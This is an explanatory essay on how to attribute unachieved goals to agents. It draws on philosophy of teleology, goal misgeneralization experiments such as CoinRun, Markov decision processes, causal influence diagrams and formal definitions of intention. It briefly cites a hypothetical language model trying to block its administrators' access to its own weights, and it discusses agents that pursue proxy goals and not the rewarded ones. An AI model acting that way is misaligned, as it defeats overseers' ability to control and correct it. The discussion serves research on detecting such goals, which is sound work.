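# When an AI agent can be said to pursue an outcome it has not yet achieved

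## What it means to attribute an unachieved goal

People often explain behaviour by an outcome that has not happened. A cat sits by a mouse hole in order to catch a mouse, and a mathematician works for thirty years on a proof that she never finishes. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists call such behaviour goal-directed, but they disagree about what makes the description correct, especially when the agent is a machine that nobody programmed with a goal. Here, an agent's *target* is the outcome, or set of outcomes, that someone takes it to pursue, and a *goal attribution* is the claim that a given agent pursues a given target. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) find "no established methodology" for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. Testing an attribution is hardest when the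 target has never come about, because there is no success to cite as evidence.

Suppose a delivery robot works in a six-storey office building. Instead of writing instructions for finding people, its makers let it drive around the lower floors, at first almost at random, and their software gave it a point whenever a parcel reached the right mail desk. Over many thousands of trips, its movements shifted towards those that had earned points. The mail desk on each of those floors is beside the lift. The robot now also gets parcels for the top floor, which it has never reached. Its log lists twenty trips with these parcels, all of which ended at the lift or inside it.

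At least four explanations fit that log. The robot may be trying to reach the sixth floor and failing because the doors close on it or somebody on another floor calls the lift away. It may be unable to try, perhaps because the button for the sixth floor is ten centimetres beyond its reach and no other action it can take would help it get there. It may be indifferent to reaching the sixth floor and drive the same round whatever the address on the parcel. Or it may be heading for the lift itself, because in training it nearly always received a point after getting there.

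Something close to that last story has happened with simpler agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes with keys and locked chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. During training, the mazes held twice as many chests as keys. When the mazes instead held twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys earned it nothing. Someone who had watched only the training runs would have had little reason to say that the agent was pursuing keys.

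### Four cases that sound alike

People in the building will say that the robot "hasn't made it to the top floor", and the phrase covers several quite different situations.

Suppose the robot will make the delivery next Tuesday. The puzzle is what could make it true today that the robot has this goal. Such cases are common in laboratories. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) describes agents that received one hard target and no easier ones to practise on. One agent had to put a lid neatly on a box with a robot arm, and first succeeded after 3,197 trials. On a task with a peg, the first success came after 15,895. The experimenters had never seen random movement solve either task. It is not obvious whether the arm was already pursuing the goal at trial 3,000, especially since it was still learning, and picked up simple skills before complex ones.

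Now suppose the owner of the building scraps the robot on Monday, so it never reaches the top floor. Until then, it could have been identical to the robot that would have succeeded on Tuesday, which raises the question of whether scrapping it can change what it was pursuing the week before. Theories that infer an agent's goals from its past successes face a related difficulty, because this robot has none. Experimenters create small versions of this case whenever they cut a run short. Arghal and colleagues had a language model steer through a grid towards a goal square, and in their main tests they ended each run at one and a half times the length of the shortest route. A run that would have succeeded one step later counted as a failure.

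The lift shaft may also stop at the fifth floor, with only a ladder beyond it, so that the robot cannot reach its target. Under some theories it then cannot pursue the target either, because an agent must be able to bring about what it pursues. This inability is relative to the robot's own arm and wheels, since another machine might climb the ladder. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask how having a goal differs from having the possibility of achieving it. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. No route is better than any other, so random wandering does as well as a determined search. In the opposite case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. A robot in a lift that always runs to the sixth floor, whatever anyone presses, would be in much the same position as that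 second mouse.

An agent can also reach a target by accident, which raises the question of how much its success shows about its aim. Suppose the robot is standing in the lift with a parcel for the sixth floor when somebody on that floor calls the lift. The doors open, the robot rolls out, and a clerk takes the parcel. Langosco and colleagues had to account for such accidents in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin. In training, the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end. But an agent that runs through a level will bump into some coins anyway, so they also worked out how often a policy that treated the coin as invisible would have collected it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent whose training coins lay anywhere in the last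 fifth of the level did go for the coin wherever it was. On an ordinary level, with the coin at the far end, both agents run right and pick it up.

The cases overlap, because a target that the robot cannot reach is also one that it never reaches. On any given evening, we cannot tell from the log whether the robot has not yet reached its target or never will, because that depends on what happens later.

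### Policies, rewards and diagrams

The robot is a *learned agent*, meaning a system whose way of acting came from training, so nobody wrote its goals into it line by line. Training produces a *policy*, which is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action or to the probabilities of different actions. The rule may not be stated explicitly anywhere in the system. If the robot runs on a neural network, the policy is spread over a very large number of numerical settings, and "in front of open doors with a parcel, it drives in" is an outsider's description of the behavior those settings produce.

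*Reward* is the number that the training procedure uses to adjust the policy. In the standard picture, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents it, the reward comes from the environment, not the agent. An agent's goal can differ from what it is rewarded for. The agent in the maze was rewarded for chests but went after keys, and Langosco and colleagues conclude that training on a reward does not guarantee that the agent learns to pursue that reward.

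To calculate anything, researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines one by five items, ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states that the environment can be in, and A is the set of actions open to the agent. P gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. R gives the reward for each such step, and γ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The grid of Arghal and colleagues is a very simple example. The states are squares, the actions are up, down, left and right, and the result of every move is certain.

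The robot's building needs some chance in it. Let there be three states, the lobby, the lift and the sixth floor, and give the robot one attempt per trip. From the lobby, driving into the lift works with probability 0.9. From the lift, pressing the top button leads to the sixth floor with probability 0.05, because on most trips somebody lower down calls the lift away. Arrival on the sixth floor earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. A robot that always drives in and presses the button then succeeds on a given trip with probability

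0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045.

If the trips are independent, the chance of twenty failures in a row is 0.955²⁰, or about 40%. About two in five such robots would therefore have the log described above, even though they did as well as anyone could in that building. If the shaft stops at the fifth floor, the 0.05 in P becomes 0. That changes a fact about the building, but the policy stays the same, and very possibly so does the log. The robot hasn't become indifferent, because indifference would be a fact about its policy.

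A Markov decision process is useful for working out what a policy will achieve. To work out which outcome an agent is pursuing, many researchers prefer a *causal diagram*, particularly the causal influence diagram. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines this as a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Decision nodes stand for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for the quantity it is supposedly maximising, and structure nodes (called chance nodes in other papers) for everything else. An arrow from one node to another means the first affects the second, and an arrow into a decision means the agent has that information when it decides.

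A causal influence diagram for the robot could have an arrow from the address on the parcel to the decision, which is the button the robot presses, and another from the decision to the outcome, which is the floor where the parcel ends up. The condition of the lift also has an arrow to the outcome, but none to the decision if the robot cannot detect a fault. The address and the outcome both have arrows to the utility, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. Specifying a policy for the decision node determines the probabilities of everything downstream. For an agent that acts many times, the diagram repeats this structure. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), for example, represents a Markov decision process as a causal influence diagram with a state, a decision and a utility for each time step.

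The utility node is a hypothesis added by whoever draws the diagram, since a camera can record the address, the button and the floor but not the utility. An engineer who suspects that the robot is heading for the lift itself would keep the rest of the drawing, add a node for the robot's position, and attach the utility to that. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) relates influence diagrams and plain causal graphs, which have no decisions or utilities, to two stances described by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A plain causal graph can represent the *physical stance*, in which one explains a thing by its physical workings, while an influence diagram can represent the *intentional stance*, in which one explains it as an agent with beliefs and desires.

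### Truth, evidence and use

Two engineers who disagree about whether the robot is trying to reach the sixth floor may be considering different questions. One may have in mind what would make the claim true and the other what would count as evidence for it, while their manager only wants to know whether the claim is useful.

Whether an attribution is true depends on certain facts, whether or not anybody checks them. These might be facts about the robot's internal workings, its training history, the building, or what the robot would do in other buildings. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) warn against deciding too quickly which facts matter. They want biologists to say what goal-directed activity is before saying what explains it, and they object to treating "goal-directed" and "having a goal" as interchangeable. For example, blood clots in response to an injury,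 and it can do so too late or in the wrong place. We can therefore call clotting goal-directed without supposing that blood has anything like a desire.

Evidence is whatever gives an observer reason to believe the claim, and the claim can be true without it. Arghal and colleagues point out that consistent failure may reflect an agent's limited capability rather than an absence of pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues similarly caution that their measure of goal-directedness may give a misleadingly low score to an agent that aims at something nobody thought to record. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a further problem in terms of beliefs, desires and actions. An observer who knows two of these can often infer the third. For example, we are fairly sure what a dog wants, so we can infer from its behaviour what it believes about an unattended plate of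 food. With a language model, we frequently know neither the goals nor the beliefs. The same is true of a robot that stops on the fifth floor with a parcel for the top floor. The address may make no difference to it, or its internal map of the building may end at the fifth floor.

Attributing a goal to an agent is useful mostly for prediction. According to the essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, we do it to predict what the agent will do in circumstances it has not met before. The essay compares two tic-tac-toe players that play identically. The first works out the best move from the rules, and the second looks up each move in a giant table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the first still plays perfectly, but the second loses to almost anyone. Saying "It is trying to win" therefore helps predict only the first player's behavior under the new rules. One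 could test the robot in a similar way by walling off the lift and building a ramp.

How the three are related is in dispute. For Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system, so an attribution that is useful enough is true. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, expects many people to find this too dependent on the interpreter, and uses Dennett's test as a method for establishing whether a system meets the conditions for agency. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) separates usefulness from truth the most, treating the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about the real nature of the system. Rajcic and Søgaard think that measuring goal-directedness shows only how a system relates to the framework chosen for modelling it.

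The dispute matters in practice for AI systems because people want to know what outcome a system is pursuing before it achieves it. A robot stuck at a lift is a nuisance at worst, but Rajcic and Søgaard also consider a language model that tries to block its administrators' access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. If people attributed that goal only after the model had first succeeded, the administrators would already be locked out.

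## Past success as the ground of a goal

A long tradition in the philosophy of science explains goals in terms of success. On this view, a system pursues an outcome if it keeps reaching that outcome from different starting points and despite interference. The system needs no thoughts or wishes, so philosophers could apply the view to missiles and kidneys as well as to cats. The delivery robot is a hard case for this view because it has brought thousands of parcels to the lower floors but none to the sixth.

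### Feedback, plasticity and persistence

The view became popular in the 1940s, when engineers were building machines that could steer themselves, some of them weapons. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to study purpose by observing how an object affects its surroundings and responds to them, without looking inside it. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer could interpret it as aiming at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on its target meets this definition, but a clock does not, because it isn't working towards any final condition, even though somebody designed it for a purpose. A gun doesn't meet it either, since someone can just as well fire it at random.

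They admitted that this was vague. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that they never defined "correlation", and that by their definition of behaviour even a motionless object behaves if the things around it move. Their account of *negative feedback* was more precise. In a system with negative feedback, the gap between its present state and the goal controls what it does next, so it corrects its own errors.

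Later philosophers, including Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, replaced the observer's interpretation with two testable properties, plasticity and persistence, which Tugby (2024) defines in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome exactly when it reaches that outcome from more than one starting position or along more than one causal path. It is *persistent* with respect to the outcome exactly when, within some range of internal and external disturbances, it compensates to stay on course. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated.

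The robot is plastic with respect to a delivery on the third floor if it gets there from both the loading bay and the post room. It is persistent if it drives round a trolley left in the corridor. It could be plastic without being persistent, for instance if it had memorised a route from each starting point and ran into the trolley every time.

Nagel's standard example of a goal-directed system was the water in the blood of mammals, which stays at about 90%. When the proportion drifts, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, until the blood is back to normal. But a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom, wherever it starts and after every push. Bedau argues in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that plasticity and persistence therefore cannot be enough for goal-directedness.

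Nagel wanted to exclude the marble too, so he added that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent, meaning that at any moment each could take any value whatever the values of the others. Bedau finds fault with several versions of this condition. If two independent variables are enough, a pendulum hung from a rubber band that stretches with the temperature would have a goal. If the system needs two independent forces that return it to its resting point, a magnet under a steel pendulum supplies the second. And if the corrections must be independent of the disturbances, the kidneys and muscles also fail, because in a persistent system the corrections match the disturbances.

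On Bedau's own account, the marble is not goal-directed because its behaviour is of no value to anything. If an animal had a marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance, the same movements would benefit the animal and would belong to a goal-directed system. This account works better for organs and tools than for learned agents, which can pick up useless habits. A robot that heads for the lift instead of the mail desk benefits nobody, but "it is heading for the lift" could still be the correct explanation of what it does.

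### The cat at the empty mousehole

Systems that fail pose a more serious difficulty. The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected in 1963 that, under Braithwaite's account, we can attribute a goal only after we have seen similar behaviour succeed. Lowell Nissen later called such accounts "trial and success" theories and complained that they leave out all behaviour that never reaches its goal.

Rosenblueth and colleagues had themselves described a machine of this kind. It steers towards a moving light but turns too far, which produces an even stronger signal to turn back, so it then turns too far the other way. The swings grow until it misses the light. They compared it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. When the patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. We would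 still say the patient was trying to drink.

Braithwaite could have dropped the requirement that the behaviour reach its goal, but Scheffler thought this would create a different problem. He imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat may be waiting for a mouse, but its crouching is equally compatible with waiting for a bird. If success isn't required, the same behaviour is compatible with indefinitely many goals. Scheffler called this the "difficulty of multiple goals".

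Nagel and Braithwaite could not answer that the cat wants a mouse, because they were trying to explain goals without relying on wants or intentions. Other philosophers hold that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal, and that representation would determine what the cat is waiting for. Tugby objects that it is hard to see how simple systems could literally have such representations.

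### What the cat would have done

In 1976, Andrew Woodfield saw that a natural way to repair the theory was to consider what the cat would have done in other circumstances. In Tugby's formulation, the cat's crouching is directed towards catching a mouse if and only if the cat would have caught a mouse, persisting as necessary, had one come out of the hole. This version allows the cat to have a goal on a day when no mouse appears.

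The definition uses "caught" rather than "chased," although a clumsy cat would satisfy "chased" more easily. Chasing a mouse is already pursuing it, so a definition that used "chased" would rely on the notion it was supposed to explain.

Suppose, however, that the cat's owner has some salmon ready and would put it down the moment a mouse appeared. The cat prefers salmon and would forget about the mouse. The definition then wrongly implies that the cat was never waiting for a mouse. Nissen gave a similar example in 1981, of someone who has the goal of unlocking a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating.

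One can try to exclude such cases by requiring the cat to keep the relevant psychological and physical properties for as long as the catch would take. The salmon case then no longer counts, because the salmon changes what the cat wants. But in other counterexamples the animal does not change. A bird of prey might try to kill but regularly only wound, perhaps because its prey casts strange shadows that disorientate the bird. If the bird met more prey, it would wound them too, so the definition implies that wounding is its goal.

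The definition can also attribute too many goals to an agent. Scheffler noted that the cat at the mousehole would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared. By the same reasoning, the definition would imply that the cat is crouching there in order to get cream.

Woodfield suggested a proviso that the behaviour would have reached the goal if there had been no obstacles. But it is hard to define an obstacle. A complete list would never end, and if an obstacle is anything that prevents the catch, the definition means only that the cat would catch a mouse unless something stopped it. That is true of every cat, whatever it is doing, and even of objects without goals, such as cushions. The robot's engineers would likewise have to decide whether a button ten centimetres out of reach is an obstacle to the robot or a limit on what it can do.

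Tugby compares this with a debate about *dispositions*, such as fragility, the disposition to break. A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks. Philosophers tried to define fragility by what would happen if somebody struck the glass, and found the same kinds of counterexample. David Lewis, for instance, imagined a plastic foam dish that makes an annoying noise when struck. A neighbour who hates the noise would come and tear the dish apart, so the dish would break if somebody struck it, even though it isn't fragile.

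Tugby does not claim to have ruled out every definition of this type. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman have more recently proposed that a thing has a disposition if it would behave in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of cases. This is attractive for learned agents because researchers can run the same policy through thousands of simulated buildings. They would still have to choose which buildings to include and what proportion is high enough, and those choices could determine whether the agent counts as having the disposition.

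Tugby suggests reversing the order of explanation. Many philosophers now treat dispositions as real properties, or *powers*, that cannot be reduced to facts about what would happen. On their view, the glass would break if struck because it is fragile, not the other way round. Goal-directedness could then be a power of a complex system, which it can exercise from various starting points and despite various obstacles. Failure no longer poses a special problem, since things have many powers they never exercise.

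Tugby's account explains how the robot could already be pursuing a delivery to the sixth floor. The engineers would still have to watch the robot or look inside it to find out whether it has the power to make that delivery or only the power to reach lifts. Tugby also concedes that it is unclear whether the account can cover impossible goals, such as reaching the sixth floor if the lift shaft ended at the fifth and the robot could not climb.

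### Goals from selection and reward

Another way to attribute a goal to a failing system is to look for successes in its history. In the 1970s, Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a creature does something for the sake of an outcome if doing it tends to bring that outcome about and the creature does it because of that tendency. Ruth Millikan and others developed a related theory of biological function. In *Teleology*, Tugby describes these *selected-effect* theories as holding that a trait's proper function is whatever natural selection favoured it for. A defective heart that never pumps still has the function of pumping, because earlier hearts pumped and were selected for doing so.

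For learned agents, training can take the place of natural selection. In *operant conditioning*, an animal comes to repeat actions that have earned it a reward. According to *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology*, Wright's analysis supports the claim that some of the resulting behaviour is goal-directed. The robot's movements likewise shifted towards those that had earned points. One could therefore say that its goal is whatever its past successes were selected for, even on a trip that ends in the lift.

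On this account, a goal depends on the system's past. If a second robot came about by accident with the same policy, it would behave like the first in every building but have no goal, because it would have no history of selection. Nagel's followers rejected this view. They held that a goal depends on how the system is organised now, so both robots would have the same goal.

What selection favoured may also differ from what the creature pursues. Wright's own example was plankton that move up and down in the water each day. He took their goal to be constant light, because they respond to artificial lamps, and the function of the movement to be a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, thinks the benefit is more likely something like avoiding predators, but accepts that goal and function can differ when two things vary together. If instead a behaviour leads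 to one effect, and that effect leads to another that helps the animal survive, selection has favoured the behaviour for both, and choosing one as "the" function is partly a matter of convention.

### The coin at the end of the level

The CoinRun experiment has this structure. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun as a game in which only the coin earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels, each with the coin next to the end wall. In every successful run, the agent moved right, reached the wall, touched the coin and received its reward.

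Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give a formal description of what can happen next. Let E be the training levels, and E′ the levels in which the coin may be anywhere. R is the reward for first touching the coin, and R′ a hypothetical reward for first reaching the right-hand end. If π is the agent's policy, and π(R) and π(R′) are the policies that earn the most of each reward, then

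on E: π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R)

on E′: π ≈ π(R′), but π(R′) ≉ π(R).

The agent behaves throughout as if it were maximising R′, which looks the same as maximising R only in the training levels. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. It differs from an ordinary breakdown because the agent still gets past the obstacles instead of ceasing to do anything sensible.

After Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it, but it did not avoid coins and collected some that lay in its way. It missed the coin slightly less often than a policy that ignored coins would have, so the experiment does not rule out a slight attraction to them.

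Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's target as moving right, rather than reaching the end of the level or the place where the coin used to be. They base this on a further test in which they made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going through it. An agent heading for the wall, or for the spot beside it, should have stopped there or come back.

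A less well-known result of the experiment concerns the two components of the training method, an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given position. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The actor went straight through the wall. The critic had learned to track the wall while the actor had learned to move in a direction, although both developed from the same training runs and the same rewards. A critic does not act, so it has a target only in a loose sense. Still, if the history of rewards is compatible with both targets, it is hard to see how that history alone could determine which one the agent pursues.

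A defender of the historical view might reply that the coin is the agent's target because only the coin ever triggered a reward, and that an agent that runs past a coin is malfunctioning, like a heart that fails to pump. This may well be a fair description of what the agent is *for*, but it is a poor guide to what the agent is pursuing, because anyone who relied on it would wrongly expect the agent to turn back for the coin. Nor would it help to count everything that regularly helped to earn the reward. Moving right, reaching the wall and touching the coin were all steps toward it, and past successes give no reason to prefer one step to another.

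### What a record of success can settle

The agent learned to get through the 100,000 levels, which differed in their layout and obstacles. This is good evidence that it could reach the right-hand end of such levels, and it makes it very unlikely that the agent was, for example, moving at random or repeating a memorised sequence of moves. Braithwaite and Nagel were right to treat success under varied conditions as important evidence. However, the conditions have to vary in ways that distinguish between the possible goals, and the CoinRun levels varied in almost everything except the position of the coin relative to the wall.

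If two possible goals always coincide, further successes cannot show which one an agent is pursuing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares several training methods in mazes where a mouse has to find cheese. In both of the cheese environments, every method earned a high reward on levels where the intended goal and a substitute for it coincided, whatever mixture of levels the agents had trained on. The methods differed meaningfully only on levels where the two goals diverged. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if a training environment is ambiguous between two substantially different goals, training in it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

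Counting successes can mislead even after someone has moved the coin. When Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but a crude program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and pits rather than searching for the coin. An image of the agent jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in plain view behind it, is more informative than the percentages. Armstrong's company had an interest in a poor result because it owns an algorithm that it offers as a remedy, but the result agrees with what Langosco and colleagues had found.

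Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin far more reliably when just 2% of its training levels had the coin in a random place. In another experiment, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Its earlier successes were equally consistent with seeking yellow things and seeking lines, so nobody could have inferred the preference for colour from them.

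A training history contains more than a list of successes, including the order in which an agent learned to pursue different objects. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) investigates whether that order can predict the agent's behaviour in unfamiliar settings. The paper borrows from psychological models of how animals learn associations, and treats an agent's goals as a few hidden quantities that change in a regular way during training. If this approach works outside the study's simple environments, the history could be useful evidence of what an agent is pursuing, even when its successes alone fit more than one goal. That evidence would rest on what is known about how such agents learn, not on the idea that having a goal consists in past success.

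On every floor where the robot trained, the mail desk was beside the lift, so its deliveries fit both the goal of reaching the desk and the goal of reaching the spot beside the lift. The engineers could test which goal it has by moving the third-floor desk to the far end of the corridor and seeing where the robot goes. It is harder to tell whether its goal extends to the sixth floor, where it has never had a success. "Take each parcel to the address on it" and "take each parcel to the address on it, if that is on one of the lower floors" describe all of the robot's past successes equally well, and a thousand more deliveries downstairs would fit both. To tell them apart, the engineers have to watch what it does with a parcel for the sixth floor.

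## Whether pursuing a target requires being able to make it true

Suppose the engineers watch the robot carrying a parcel for the sixth floor. On every trip it drives into the lift, stretches its arm towards the top button and stops ten centimetres short. One engineer says it is obviously trying to reach the sixth floor. Another replies that a machine cannot pursue something it has no means of achieving, so it is only raising its arm. Each could cite a formal definition. Some computer scientists define goals so that an agent can have only those it is able to achieve, while others require only that the agent does not regard the goal as hopeless.

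### Wanting, trying, intending and pursuing

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing verbs that have different requirements, such as "want" and "intend". A football supporter watching from another country can want her team to win without having any power over the result or doing anything about it. Intending requires more. Ashton, in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), holds that a spectator can intend a result only if he believes that some action open to him would affect it. Ashton also requires the agent to act, because otherwise an intention would be no different from a daydream.

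Most philosophers would find that last condition too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, commitment distinguishes this intention from a wish. The reviewer is disposed to keep her intention without reconsidering it, and she plans other things around it. Such planning works best if her intentions fit with each other and with her beliefs, so Bratman thinks it is irrational for people to intend two things they know they cannot do together.

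Trying requires less than intending does, since people can rationally try to open a jar that they doubt they can open. *Pursuing* a target is more like trying than like intending, except that it can go on for years and consist largely of waiting. Animals and machines can also pursue targets, though they may have no plans of the kind Bratman describes. Most of the philosophical literature is about intending, so its conclusions need checking before anyone applies them to a robot.

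One of the encyclopedia's examples is evidence against the second engineer's view. A man intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn, so he can no longer do what he intends. He is still aiming at the shortest route, and that aim explains why he hurries past the pleasant detour through the park.

### Five versions of the requirement

The claim that nobody can pursue an unachievable outcome could mean at least five things, which the table lists from strictest to most lenient.

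| Requirement | A case that passes | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has the ability to bring the target about reliably enough | The robot has a parcel for the third floor, where it delivers nearly everything | The robot can reach the top button, but gets to the sixth floor on only 4.5% of trips |
| The agent has influence, so that what it does changes the probability of the target | The same robot, which would never arrive if it stayed in the lobby | The lift shaft stops at the fifth floor, and the robot cannot climb the ladder |
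| The target is possible for some agent | The same delivery, since another machine could climb the ladder | Mathematicians look for a proof that does not exist |
| The agent believes that the target is possible | The same mathematicians, who are convinced that there is a proof | A robot presses whichever button matches the label and has no beliefs about what is possible |
| The agent does not believe that the target is impossible | The same robot, which has no such belief | A driver turns the key although she is certain that the battery is dead |

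An agent that can change the odds of an outcome has at least some chance of producing it, so influence implies that the target is possible for somebody. Whether an agent believes it can do something is separate from whether it can. The encyclopedia describes someone recovering from paralysis who can clench his fist but isn't sure that he can. The mathematicians, by contrast, are confident they can do something that they can't.

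An agent that is able to bring about an outcome can normally influence whether it happens, but there are exceptions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, discuss a standard one. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle while Billy stands by with another rock, ready to throw if she doesn't. Suzy is able to shatter the bottle, and does, but she has no influence over whether it ends up shattered, because Billy would have shattered it if she hadn't.

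### Goals in two logics

In the 1990s, researchers who wanted to build software agents wrote several logics for reasoning about what such agents know, want and do. The KARO logic of van Linder, van der Hoek and Meyer includes one of the strictest definitions of a goal. Its name stands for knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities, and the definition is

Goalᵢ φ = Wᵢ φ ∧ Cᵢ φ ∧ ¬φ ∧ ◇ᵢ φ.

The letter i stands for the agent, φ for a statement describing the outcome, and ∧ for "and". Wᵢ φ means the agent wishes for φ, and Cᵢ φ means it has chosen φ from among its wishes. ¬φ means φ is not true yet. ◇ᵢ φ means φ is *implementable*, meaning the agent has both the ability and the opportunity to perform a finite sequence of basic actions that would result in φ.

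By this definition, a robot that cannot reach the button does not have the sixth floor as a goal. If a janitor lowers the button by ten centimetres overnight, the robot acquires that goal without having changed in any way. This may suit a designer who wants an agent to plan only for wishes that it can fulfil, but it is less helpful for explaining why the robot keeps raising its arm. The condition ¬φ, that the goal is not yet true, causes a similar problem. Suppose a clerk has already carried a parcel upstairs, and the robot is still driving around looking for it. The definition implies that delivering the parcel is no longer the robot's goal, even though that goal explains what the robot is doing.

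Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, put beliefs in the place of these facts. They define an *achievement goal* as

A-GOAL x p = GOAL x (LATER p) ∧ BEL x ¬p,

where x is the agent and p the outcome. BEL x ¬p means that p is false in every course of events compatible with what x believes. GOAL x (LATER p) means that in every course of events x has chosen to aim for, p is false now and true at some later time. If x also keeps the goal until it believes either that p has come true or that p never will, the goal is *persistent*. The robot that searches for a parcel already upstairs now has a goal, because it believes that nobody has delivered the parcel.

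Cohen and Levesque also assume that an agent chooses only among courses of events that are compatible with its beliefs. So p comes true in at least one course of events that the agent has not ruled out, which means the agent cannot believe that p will never happen. This requirement is the most lenient in the table.

The definition of an achievement goal is also too lenient to capture pursuit. Someone lying awake at night may believe that it is dark and that the sun will rise. The sun rises in every course of events compatible with her beliefs, and therefore in every one she could choose. Sunrise thus counts as an achievement goal for her, and she will even persist in it until dawn. Cohen and Levesque define intention separately, in terms of the agent's own actions, so they do not have to say that she intends the sunrise. But their definition of an achievement goal does not distinguish what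 an agent pursues from what it merely expects, because it does not require the agent's actions to make a difference.

### What the agent would do if the outcome came free

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intention that centres on the agent's action. An agent intended to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that action just as good for the agent. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

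In its full form, the test compares two expected values:

E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU_(Y_π|W)].

Here π is the policy the agent follows, and π̂ is another policy it could have followed. U stands for the agent's utilities, Σ adds them up, and E averages over everything that depends on chance. Y is a set of variables that includes the outcome. The subscript on the right means that, in the circumstances listed in W, an imagined outsider fixes those variables at the values they would have had under π. The left side is the total utility the agent can expect from its own policy, and the right side is the total it could expect from the alternative if the outsider fixed those variables.

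Y and W must also be as small as possible. If the inequality still holds without a given variable or circumstance, then that variable or circumstance was not part of the agent's reason. Y has to be a set because people often act for several reasons at once. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and none of these would have been enough alone. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but the minimality condition excludes this from Y.

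Suppose the parcel's arrival on the sixth floor is worth 1 to the robot that can reach the top button. The robot's policy then has an expected value of 0.045, its chance of success on a trip, while staying in the lobby is worth 0. Now suppose the parcel is guaranteed to arrive on exactly the trips where the robot's policy would have worked, even if the robot stays in the lobby. Staying is then also worth 0.045, and the inequality holds. If the guarantee covered fewer trips, staying would be worth less than going. So the robot goes in order to make the delivery on the trips where going works.

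When a trip fails, the robot has not intentionally caused a delivery, but it still follows its policy because of the trips on which it might succeed. Those trips are part of the robot's model of the world, so Ward and colleagues maintain that intent does not depend on success.

They prove that the definition requires two paths of arrows in the causal diagram, one from the decision to the outcome and another from the outcome to the agent's utility. The person waiting for sunrise lacks the first path, and Bob lacks the second with respect to Alice's car, since its destruction is worth nothing to him. Having both paths does not guarantee that the agent intends the outcome, because that also depends on the probabilities and utilities in the model.

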